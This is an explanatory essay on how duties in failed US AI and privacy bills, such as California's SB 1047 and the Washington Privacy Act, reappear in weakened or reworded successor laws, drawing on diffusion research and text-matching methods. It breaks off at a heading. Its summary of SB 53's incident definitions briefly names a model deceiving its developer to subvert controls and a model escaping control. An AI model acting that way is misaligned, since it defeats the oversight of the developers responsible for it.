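# How AI Oversight Duties Spread and Change After a Law Fails

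## What AI laws require and how they fail

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. Typical duties are to assess the harm a system may do, to let an outsider check a company's safety work, and to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. In the United States, states do most of this lawmaking because Congress has passed no general AI statute. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

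Most bills in any field fail, so that ratio is less striking than what happened to some prominent ones. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026, Associated Press) reports that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several wide-ranging AI bills, and that lawmakers then proposed narrower ones. A successor law is a later bill or law that takes over part of a failed law's content, in the same place or elsewhere. Legislators rarely carry over a whole text. They keep, drop and rewrite individual duties, so following the process requires separating those duties first.

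### The five parts of a duty

In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom introduced a syntax for sorting the statements that govern behaviour into rules, norms and shared strategies. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023) describe the current version in *The Institutional Grammar*. A statement that directs behaviour has up to six components: an actor, an action, an object of the action, a word such as "shall" or "may" that sets how binding the statement is, a context, and an "or else". The context consists of the conditions that activate the duty and the constraints on how or when the actor carries it out. In one of their examples, from water regulation, owners of existing wastewater plants shall submit a maintenance plan to a department within one year, or else the department will suspend the plant's licence.

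Five questions are enough to compare AI laws: who has the duty, what they must do, what triggers the duty, what the deadline is, and what happens after a breach.

The incident-reporting clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is a good example because it is short. Its main requirement is that "a frontier developer shall report any critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

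| Part of the duty | In SB 53's reporting clause |
| --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to |
| What they must do | Report the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| What triggers it | Discovery of a critical safety incident |
| By when | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
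| What follows a breach | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

SB 53 sets the penalty for the reporting duty in the last row in a separate section, which covers only large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer owes the same report on the same deadline, but the act attaches no civil penalty if it never files. Crawford and Ostrom call a "shall" without an "or else" a norm rather than a rule, so the same sentence of SB 53 is a rule for large frontier developers and a norm for smaller ones.

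The trigger depends just as heavily on text outside the clause. Siddiki and colleagues distinguish statements that direct behaviour from statements that define things, and in AI law the definitions do a great deal of the work. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their alteration or removal, if death or bodily injury results;
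- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that harm has already occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not have to be reported. The act's whistleblower chapter defines the same kind of incident to also include a theft of weights that causes only property damage. A legislator could therefore widen or narrow the reporting duty considerably by changing only the definition.

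### Frontier laws and high-risk laws

Two kinds of AI law recur. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025), a survey of state AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, covers them under separate headings, safety and discrimination.

Frontier laws concern rare and very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. These laws bind developers, and the computing threshold keeps the number covered small. Developers'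 main duties are to publish a frontier AI framework (an account of how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks), to report incidents and, in some versions, to undergo a third-party audit of whether they follow the law or their own framework. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all frontier laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes them as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations.

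A frontier AI law can require little of developers. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill sets no particular standards for its disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The enacted text is somewhat stronger because it also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework itself.

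High-risk laws address harms to individuals. They cover AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat or a place at school, and they bind both developers and the "deployers" who use the systems. Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the model case. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists its duties: to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, share information about systems, conduct impact assessments, run a risk-management programme, give consumers notices and explanations, and notify the attorney general of known or foreseeable discrimination. An impact assessment is a documented review of the harm a system may do to the people an organisation uses it on.

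The families also have different origins. The high-risk family grew out of privacy statutes already in force. By Kohler's count in early 2025, nineteen states had adopted comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, and most of those laws regulate automated decisions or profiling, often through disclosure, impact assessments and a right to opt out. Kohler sees a resemblance to Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similar effects. The frontier family grew largely out of company practice. According to the legislative findings in SB 53, the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry norm, though not all of them reported consistently.

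High-risk laws also have many more potential opponents than frontier laws, which probably affects how they fare. A high-risk law can reach any bank, hospital, landlord or employer that buys the software, while a frontier law binds only a handful of AI companies.

### Kinds of failure

A law can fail at several stages, and the stage determines who stopped it.

- Veto: the legislature passes a bill and the governor rejects it. Governor Gavin Newsom did this in 2024 to California's SB 1047, a frontier bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to take care not to cause catastrophic harm, as Kohler recounts.
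- Lapse: the session ends before the legislature has finished with the bill. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed this way in January 2025.
- Withdrawal: the body that proposed a measure takes it back. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) lists the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to adapt civil liability rules to AI.
- Revocation: an executive cancels an executive act. President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025.
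- Repeal before the effective date: the law passes, the governor signs it, and the legislature replaces it before anyone has to comply. Colorado's governor signed the replacement for that state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to apply on 30 June, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.
- Preemption: the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. In August 2025 a federal court held that a federal statute preempts California's AB 2655, a law on election deepfakes.

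A strict law can survive because bills to amend it lapse. Several competing bills to amend Colorado's act lapsed in 2025, and the legislature managed only to postpone when the act would apply, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. When a proposal is withdrawn, some policymakers may still be interested in it. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of that proposal, records that one parliamentary committee thought the directive premature and unnecessary, while the Polish presidency of the Council wanted to keep working on it.

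Unlike the other ways a law can fail, preemption leaves the statute on the books. California's AB 2655 required social media companies to remove election-related deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) found that the law conflicts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The injunction bars California from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble, but the court's reasoning applies to any provider of an interactive computer service, so other platforms could expect to win on the same ground.

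States also preempt local AI rules. SB 53 displaces any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A government can also seek preemption without achieving it. In the year to November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

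### What a failed law leaves behind

Most of these measures failed before their duties applied, so there is no record of their effects. No developer reported an incident under SB 1047, and no employer had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's 2024 act. Biden's order is an exception, since federal agencies worked under it for more than a year.

Failed AI laws differ from the failures that political scientists usually study because a vetoed bill produces no outcome data. Craig Volden's *Failures* (2016) compared pairs of US states using their welfare-to-work policies from 1997 to 2002. When both states had the same policy and it failed in one, as measured by employment, welfare rolls or poverty, the other became much more likely to abandon it. This happened more often when the two states were ideologically similar and when the state doing the learning had a more professional legislature.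 Every step of that process needs outcome data. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) makes the general point that policymakers "cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried."

A vetoed bill still leaves behind its text and a political record. The text contains worked-out definitions, thresholds and deadlines that a drafter elsewhere can reuse with almost no effort. The record shows who lobbied against the bill, how legislators voted and what the governor objected to. Shipan and Volden include the politics of adoption among the things governments observe in one another, so they can still learn from a veto, but only in a limited way. A veto is good evidence of what a particular governor would sign in a particular year, but very weak evidence of whether the duty would have prevented any harm.

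### Four routes and the legal transplant

Policy diffusion is the process in which one government's choices affect the choices of another. Researchers usually distinguish four routes.

Learning means adopting or changing a policy because of what another case showed about its effects or its political prospects. Emulation means copying a policy because of who has adopted it or because it has become the accepted form. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, describe emulation as the influence of a policy's perceived appropriateness. Shipan and Volden, who call emulation "imitation", illustrate the difference with a child who keeps away from a hot stove after seeing someone burned by it, which is learning, and a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, which is imitation.

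Competition means setting policy so as not to lose firms, investment or standing to other jurisdictions. It can discourage a law if companies might leave, or encourage one if everybody gains from uniform rules. Coercion means changing policy because a more powerful government threatens or imposes penalties. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), describe how powerful countries and lenders do this internationally by threatening sanctions or promising aid. Within a federation, the central government applies pressure by attaching conditions to funding and, at the extreme, by preempting the laws of member states.

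The routes are hard to tell apart in practice because, under several of them, a government becomes more likely to adopt a policy once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden tried to separate them using antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of all four, with imitation fading faster than the others and larger cities better at learning. They also conceded that a single event can work through several routes at once. For example, a neighbouring city's restaurant smoking ban is both a chance to learn and an economic consideration.

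Failed laws fit this scheme a little awkwardly because researchers built it around adoptions. Emulation needs an adopter worth copying, and a vetoed bill has none. A failed bill's ideas would therefore probably spread mainly through learning until a governor signs a successor, and emulation would start with that first successor. Competition and coercion can act even earlier, by causing the bill to fail.

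A legal transplant is a rule taken from one legal system and enacted in another. It may come about by any of the four routes, which describe why a rule moved. Transplants range from word-for-word copies to rules that the receiving legislature has heavily reworked. Even an exact copy may operate differently because different courts interpret it and a different agency enforces it.

### Survival, dilution and disappearance

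Each duty in a failed law can survive, be diluted, or disappear. It survives if a successor law contains it with each of its five parts as strict as before or stricter. It is diluted if a successor keeps it but makes it cover fewer parties or events, require less, or carry weaker enforcement. It disappears if no successor contains it in any form.

A legislature could weaken SB 53's incident-reporting duty by confining it to large frontier developers, accepting a yearly summary instead of individual reports, dropping deception from the list of incidents, extending the deadline from 15 days to 90, or removing the penalty. After any of these changes, a journalist could still accurately write that the resulting law requires incident reporting.

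A successor can strengthen a duty in one respect and weaken it in another. For example, it might cut the reporting deadline to three days but require reports only after someone has died. There is no formula for weighing the faster reporting against the much narrower coverage, and calling the duty simply "stronger" or "weaker" would hide one of the two changes.

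## How bill text travels and how researchers detect copying

Bills are public documents, so a legislator can copy another state's text, change the state's name and introduce it. Often someone gives the legislator the text. *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) traces Utah's privacy law to a phone call in late 2019, when a lawyer for technology companies in California suggested to Utah state senator Kirk Cullimore that the state pass its own business-friendly law. The lawyer also sent some wording, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, helped with the substitute text that Cullimore later brought to a hearing. The governor signed the bill in March 2022.

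Privacy law is a well-documented example of how bill text travels. The high-risk AI laws came from privacy law, and some of the same people and organisations now work on both.

### Who carries the text

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but few have the staff to write one on a technical subject. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) note in *Laboratories of Capture* that a single aide may have to analyse hundreds of bills in a session. A finished draft is therefore valuable to legislators, whoever supplies it.

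Bill text often comes from company lobbyists. Feathers and Ng reviewed testimony, public comments and lobbying records in the 31 states that had considered consumer privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two industry groups. Seventy-five of them had ties to a single firm in Sausalito, California. These counts don't measure how much text the lobbyists supplied. Many states do not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they worked on, let alone which words they asked for.

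Nonprofits also spread bill text, either by writing model bills, as the American Legislative Exchange Council does for conservative legislators, or by advising sponsors. Dave Marsden, the state senator who sponsored Virginia's privacy law, relied on the Future of Privacy Forum for what he called "neutral answering of questions". Feathers and Ng found that technology companies made up more than three quarters of the forum's listed funders. The forum replied that large technology companies provide a small percentage of its money and that donors do not set its agenda. Fewer consumer advocates took part. At the public hearings on Utah's bill, only Consumer Reports called for stronger protections, and Marsden said of the Virginia bill that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything."

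Legislators also share drafts with one another. Those who work on AI have a multistate working group through which sponsors in different states can contact each other directly, and Colorado's 2024 AI Act drew on a Connecticut bill. In 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, a vice president of the software company Workday told Axios that the company had come to see some state lawmakers as a "shadow Congress" on AI. In the same article, the head of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, welcomed states copying each other's model bills because it makes compliance easier for companies.

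### The Washington Privacy Act

Washington State never enacted the Washington Privacy Act, though the state Senate passed versions in 2019 and 2020. Byte Back's *2021 Washington Privacy Act Released* (2021) reports that the first failed in the lower house and the second died because the two chambers could not agree on amendments. The Senate passed another version in March 2021 by 48 votes to 1, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report 2SSB 5062* (2021). Digital Policy Alert's *Re-introduction of Washington Data Privacy Act (SB 5062)* dates that bill's final failure to 10 March 2022. The main disagreement was over whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke the law.

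Washington's bill did far better in other states. In *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, Francis (2025) classes eighteen of the nineteen comprehensive state privacy laws as versions of the Washington framework. Those eighteen cover about 108 million people, compared with 39 million under California's law, the only one that does not follow the framework. Francis works for the Future of Privacy Forum, which took part in this history. But Zeng and colleagues, whose publisher campaigns against industry influence on these laws, also trace the Virginia model back to Washington's bill, so the link to Washington does not depend on one side's account.

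Virginia enacted the framework first. Senator Marsden told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Virginia legislators introduced the bill on 20 January 2021, fifteen days after the Washington sponsors filed that year's version, and had passed it in both chambers by 5 February. Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law, the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act* noted its resemblance to Washington's bill at the time. "I think we've improved on the Washington bill," Marsden said in Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*, adding that other states might use Virginia's version.

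The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5062* (2021) and the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-576. Scope; exemptions* both cover companies that do business in the state "or produce products or services that are targeted to residents of" it, an identical run of eleven words. In the law firm Greenberg Traurig's copy of the Virginia statute, *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, the definition of corporate control matches Washington's except for the numbering and one missing "a". The section list in the Code of Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act* follows Washington's topics in nearly the same order, and both have sections headed "Data protection assessments" and "Responsibility according to role".

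| Provision | Washington's bill | Virginia's act | Legal effect of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main size test | Data on "100,000 consumers or more" | Data on "at least 100,000 consumers" | None |
| Test for smaller data sellers | 25,000 consumers and over 25 percent of revenue from selling data | 25,000 consumers and over 50 percent of revenue | Fewer small data sellers covered |
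| Meaning of "sale" | Exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration" | Exchange for "monetary consideration" | Swapping data for services no longer counts |

The matching definition of control is weaker evidence of copying than the matching numbers. The definition is standard business-law wording, and California's 2018 privacy act has nearly the same passage, so Virginia's drafter could have found it in several places. But nothing about privacy requires a law to start at 100,000 consumers, or at 25,000 for companies that make most of their money selling data, and two drafters working separately would be unlikely to choose both numbers.

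The three-word change to the definition of "sale" probably matters more than everything the drafter kept. If a retailer gives customer records to an advertising firm in return for free analytics, it has sold the records under Washington's definition but not under Virginia's, which counts only exchanges for money. In Washington's bill, the definition affects both the consumer's right to opt out of sales and one of the triggers for a mandatory data protection assessment. The difference in the revenue test affects far fewer companies, only those that hold data on at least 25,000 but fewer than 100,000 consumers and earn more than a quarter but no more than half of their revenue from selling it.

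Colorado's privacy law restored the phrase "or other valuable", returning the provision to full strength after the first successor law had weakened it. Colorado may not have taken the phrase from Washington's text, since Francis traces some of the stronger provisions in Colorado's and Connecticut's laws to California.

Washington's bill also contains an early form of the duties in high-risk AI laws. It would have required companies to assess any profiling that carried a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment or disparate impact. It would also have given consumers a right to opt out of profiling used in decisions on lending, housing, insurance, education, employment, health care and other areas, a list close to the one in high-risk AI laws.

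Oddly, many states preferred Washington's failed bill to California's enacted law. Francis suggests that California's act was a poor template because ballot initiatives, amendments and regulations kept changing it, and mentions coordinated lobbying for the Washington framework as another possible cause. Both could be true. After Virginia's governor signed the act in 2021, lobbyists could also point to a state that had adopted the framework. Feathers and Ng found that the Internet Association, an industry group, urged Minnesota's legislators to "mirror" Virginia's law. The State Privacy and Security Coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a bill that did not follow it closely enough. This is what one would expect if emulation needs an enacted law to copy, which Virginia provided using Washington's text.

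States have since moved further from the template. IAPP's *Retrospective 2024 in comprehensive state data privacy law* describes Maryland's 2024 act as departing from the Washington framework in many ways, including its limits on how much data companies may collect. Johnson (2026), in *The State of Privacy*, finds that the vast majority of broad state privacy laws still share provisions but define key terms in meaningfully different ways.

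### Adoption models

A case history cannot show how typical it is. For that, political scientists use adoption models, which estimate what makes a state without a policy more likely to adopt it in a given year. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{P_{it}}{1-P_{it}} = \alpha + \beta X_{it} + \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} A_{j,t-1}$$

Here $P_{it}$ is the chance that state $i$ adopts the policy in year $t$, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. $X_{it}$ stands for the state's own traits, such as its income or which party governs it. $A_{j,t-1}$ equals 1 if state $j$ had adopted the policy by the previous year and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much state $j$'s adoption counts in the equation for state $i$.

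The weights express the researcher's theory of which states influence which others. Many studies give weight to bordering states, with some justification. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that legislators particularly like to cite neighbouring states when arguing for a new policy. Other studies weight states by ideology or party. If $\rho$ is positive, a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy once the states weighted as its influences have done so.

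This model has no place for failed laws. $A_j$ is 0 if a governor vetoed the bill and also 0 if nobody ever proposed one. The remedy is another term:

$$\log\frac{P_{it}}{1-P_{it}} = \alpha + \beta X_{it} + \rho \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} A_{j,t-1} + \phi \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} F_{j,t-1}$$

$F_{j,t-1}$ equals 1 if a comparable bill had failed in state $j$ by the previous year. A negative $\phi$ would mean that states are less likely to legislate after failures elsewhere, and a positive $\phi$ that they are more likely to, as one would expect if sponsors reuse failed bills.

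In a hypothetical example, a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting in a given year and five similar states, each with a weight of 0.2. If three of the five have adopted and $\rho$ is 1, the log-odds rise by 0.6 and the chance rises to about 8.7 percent. If bills also failed in the other two states, the chance is about 7.3 percent when $\phi$ is −0.5 and about 10.5 percent when $\phi$ is +0.5.

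An estimate of $\phi$ near zero would be hard to interpret, because failures might discourage some states and help others. A positive estimate would not prove that any state had copied text, because a scandal could prompt bills in twenty states at once, and some would fail before others passed. If adoption is defined as passing any AI law, a badly diluted successor counts the same as a full one, so a study of failed laws would have to run the model separately for each duty.

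### Proximity and party

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, fitted an adoption model to 602 policies that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. The model has no failure term. It uses a measure of whether earlier adopters were concentrated among the third of other states most similar to the state in question (about fifteen), rather than a plain weighted sum. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If sixteen states have adopted a policy and five of them are among the fifteen similar states, about as many as chance would produce, the measure is 0.01. If ten of them are, it is 0.998.

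They did this for geography, demographic and economic similarity, Republican vote share, and party control of state government. Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s, with a coefficient of 0.42, as in the 1970s, when it was 0.36. The coefficient on vote share rose from 0.10 to 0.48. Party control was an inconsistent predictor until the 1990s, but by the 2010s it was the strongest one for states where a single party held the governorship and both chambers, with a coefficient of 0.64. On that estimate, going from a chance pattern to near-complete clustering among states under the same party multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. States with divided government showed no tendency to follow other divided states.

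Another possible explanation is that voters in these states want the same policies. DellaVigna and Kim tested this by controlling for migration between states and for how similar voters' policy views were in national surveys. The party-control coefficient for the 2000s and 2010s fell only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55.

DellaVigna and Kim stress that these are correlations, but they also looked at what happened when a state went from divided government to one-party control. Over the next four years, the chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward the party in control rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies that leaned the other way. That is a large increase, given that the average chance of adopting a given policy in a given year is around 5 percent. They found the effect in data for 1990 to 2020 and nothing similar for 1950 to 1989.

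One of their simulations is directly relevant to California's AI laws. It models how a hypothetical policy introduced in California would spread under the patterns of different decades. With the 1990s estimates, the policy spread through the West and to some similar states farther away, such as Florida. With the 2010s estimates, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it despite being close by.

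Privacy law spread across party lines. Utah and Texas have versions of the Washington framework, and so do Colorado and Connecticut, perhaps because companies were asking for the same law everywhere. That would give legislators in both parties a reason to pass it. A duty that companies oppose lacks this support and is more likely to stay within one party's states.

### Studies of state AI bills

There is less statistical work on AI bills. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, 27 of which became law. Its adoption model includes whether a bordering or ideologically close state had already adopted an AI law, but neither factor was statistically significant.

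That is weak evidence against diffusion. In the version of the model where a state leaves the data after its first AI law, the coefficient for bordering states is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94. A neighbour's law could therefore have cut the odds by more than half, multiplied them fifteenfold, or had any effect in between. With 27 enacted bills and fifteen explanatory variables, the study could hardly have detected a moderate effect.

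Parinandi and colleagues are more confident that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely to when Democrats controlled the whole state government. The inflation result is somewhat suspect because they used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the result could reflect anything else that was different about 2021 and 2022. In a separate analysis of roll-call votes, liberal and Democratic legislators were more likely to support AI bills that protect consumers, while bills aimed at economic development showed no clear partisan pattern.

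Parinandi and colleagues count the AI bills that legislators had previously introduced in the same state. They do not present this variable as a measure of failure, but it comes close to one, because a state leaves the data after its first AI law, so any bills from earlier years had not become law. Each such bill roughly doubled the odds of adoption (a coefficient of 0.69, with a standard error of 0.32). Legislators may have been learning from their own defeats, or some legislatures may simply be more interested in AI bills and so produce more failures and more laws. The result also depends on removing states after their first law. In a version that keeps them in the data, the coefficient drops to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

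*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers the more recent period, with 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025, including ones that legislatures rejected or let die. The researchers looked for combinations of conditions that go with high or low bill activity. High activity went with a Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a younger population, or with high income combined with a Democratic governor. Low activity went with a Republican-leaning electorate, or with an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

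Their collection must be selective, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted more than 1,200 bills for 2025 alone. The method treats each state as a separate case, so it cannot show whether one state's bill influenced another's. But it does suggest where a new sponsor is most likely to take up a failed law's content.

Neither study can track a particular duty from one bill to another. The earlier one counts a law creating a committee to promote AI the same as one barring insurers from using discriminatory algorithms. Its data also end before the release of ChatGPT and any of the frontier bills.

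### Counting shared words

Researchers compare the texts of bills and laws to see which parts were reused. They usually split each document into every run of $n$ consecutive words and count the runs that appear in both. Short runs can match without any copying because statutes share stock phrases such as "for the purposes of". A shared run of ten words is much less likely to be a coincidence.

Text matching is good at finding copied language but is a poor measure of whether the copy has the same effect. Suppose one state's bill says, "A developer shall report any unauthorised access to a model's weights within 15 days." A second state adopts the clause but inserts "that results in death" after "weights", which limits the duty to access that causes death. All fourteen original words remain in the same order, and ten of the twelve three-word runs still match. In a 5,000-word bill, the same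 insertion would break at most nine of the 4,991 ten-word runs, so 99.8 percent would still match.

If developers discover forty cases of unauthorised access in a year and one leads to a death, the first state receives forty reports and the second receives one. The second state's duty covers more than 97 percent fewer cases, but a text comparison would rate the two bills as practically identical.

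Word counts can also miss copying. Virginia's drafter changed "100,000 consumers or more" to "at least 100,000 consumers", which breaks up the runs of matching words without changing the legal meaning. A thorough paraphrase would go undetected. Word counts are therefore best for finding pairs of texts worth reading, after which somebody has to compare the five parts of each duty.

Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues applied the method to school guidance on AI, rather than statutes, in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026). They compared 1,539 pages of documents from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico with model guidance from TeachAI, a nonprofit. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases, but the phrases overlap, so a single copied sentence of thirty words adds 21 to the count. They also found 88 sentences that were nearly identical in meaning, using a measure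 that compares numerical representations of whole sentences and so tolerates some rewording. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

Memon and colleagues also checked citations, so what the departments acknowledged can be compared with what they copied. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI and 21 cite at least one other state. But only eight of the 61 citations to other states acknowledge taking something specific, such as a passage or a model policy. The rest are footnotes and reading lists, so the citations are a much better guide to what the departments had read than to what they had copied.

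Departments in the same region were no more alike in the sources they cited than departments in different regions, and the topics they covered showed no relation to party. An adoption model with a term for bordering states would probably have found no neighbour effect, despite plenty of copying, because the text came from one central source. The same could be true of AI bills, which is another reason not to conclude much from the missing neighbour effect in Parinandi and colleagues' study.

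School guidance is easier to copy than law because it is not binding, no legislature votes on it, and companies have little reason to fight it. Statutes that carry penalties therefore probably contain less verbatim copying.

### Common causes and missing failures

Governments can produce similar texts without influencing one another, because drafters with the same problem may reach the same solution independently, especially if existing law encourages it. Nearly all the school guidance documents cover data privacy, for instance, and Memon and colleagues think this may be because federal student-privacy laws already exist and are easy to cite.

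A common source is harder to rule out. If a lobbyist gives the same draft to legislators in two states, the texts will match even if neither legislature knows about the other. This is not policy diffusion in the strict sense, because neither government's choice affected the other's. DellaVigna and Kim name a shared lobbyist as one reason neighbouring states might adopt the same policy, but their data don't include the text of the laws, so they cannot show whether this happened. Shared arbitrary details help to show that two texts are related. Showing which one borrowed from the other also requires dates and, ideally, a sponsor who admits the borrowing. The link from Washington to Virginia is unusual in having all three kinds of evidence.

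The other difficulty is that most diffusion research starts from policies that spread. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations*, called this pro-innovation bias. Researchers study successful innovations and come to treat adoption as normal and desirable. DellaVigna and Kim, for example, include a policy in their data only once a state has adopted it, and they drop policies with fewer than five adopters from their adoption model. Their main database does not record whether a state later rescinded a law, on the grounds that this is rare.

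Those choices would leave out most of what happens to failed AI laws. A database built this way would omit SB 1047 and count Colorado as a permanent adopter of its 2024 AI Act, despite the repeal. It would list Virginia as the inventor of the Washington Privacy Act and Washington as a state that never adopted it.

Parinandi and colleagues offer a partial remedy in an additional analysis that scores each bill by how far it got: 1 for introduction, 2 for passing one chamber, 3 for passing both and 4 for the governor's approval. A vetoed bill such as SB 1047 would score 3, compared with 1 for a bill that never left committee. Their results were largely the same as in the adoption model. The scale has no score for repeal, so Colorado's act would still get a 4.

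Volden's welfare study covers policies that states abandoned, but it compares only pairs of states that both have the policy, so its data cannot include vetoed bills. One could adapt the design by pairing a state where a bill failed with one where a similar bill is still pending, and checking which duties the second state's sponsors then cut. The measure of failure would have to be a veto or a lost vote instead of employment or poverty figures.

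## Learning from a veto in California

Policy learning usually means learning about a policy's effects, and political learning means learning who will fight a bill and what a governor will sign. Legislators can draw only political lessons from a vetoed bill, unless experts study the problem some other way.

California is a good place to look for both kinds of learning because the main actors stayed the same. Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then wrote its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Policy diffusion takes two governments, so a state learning from its own failed bill is not strictly a case of it. But SB 53 was the first frontier AI law that any state enacted, so the first such law other states could copy lacked the duties California had dropped.

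### SB 1047 as passed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million. Coverage did not depend on the developer's revenue. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

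Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

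Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The bill prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. This prohibition went further than any other clause because the developer did not set the limit itself.

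Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would have required developers only to take reasonable care, the default standard in common law, not to prevent every harm. A court judging whether a developer had met that standard could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

To support these duties, the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, rather than from 2028 as in a version that a California Assembly committee had considered. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether the customer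 intended to do so, and be able to cut the customer off. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers among employees, contractors and unpaid advisers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations.

For a first violation, the largest penalties would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations, up to 30 percent. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction or damages.

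### The reasons for the veto

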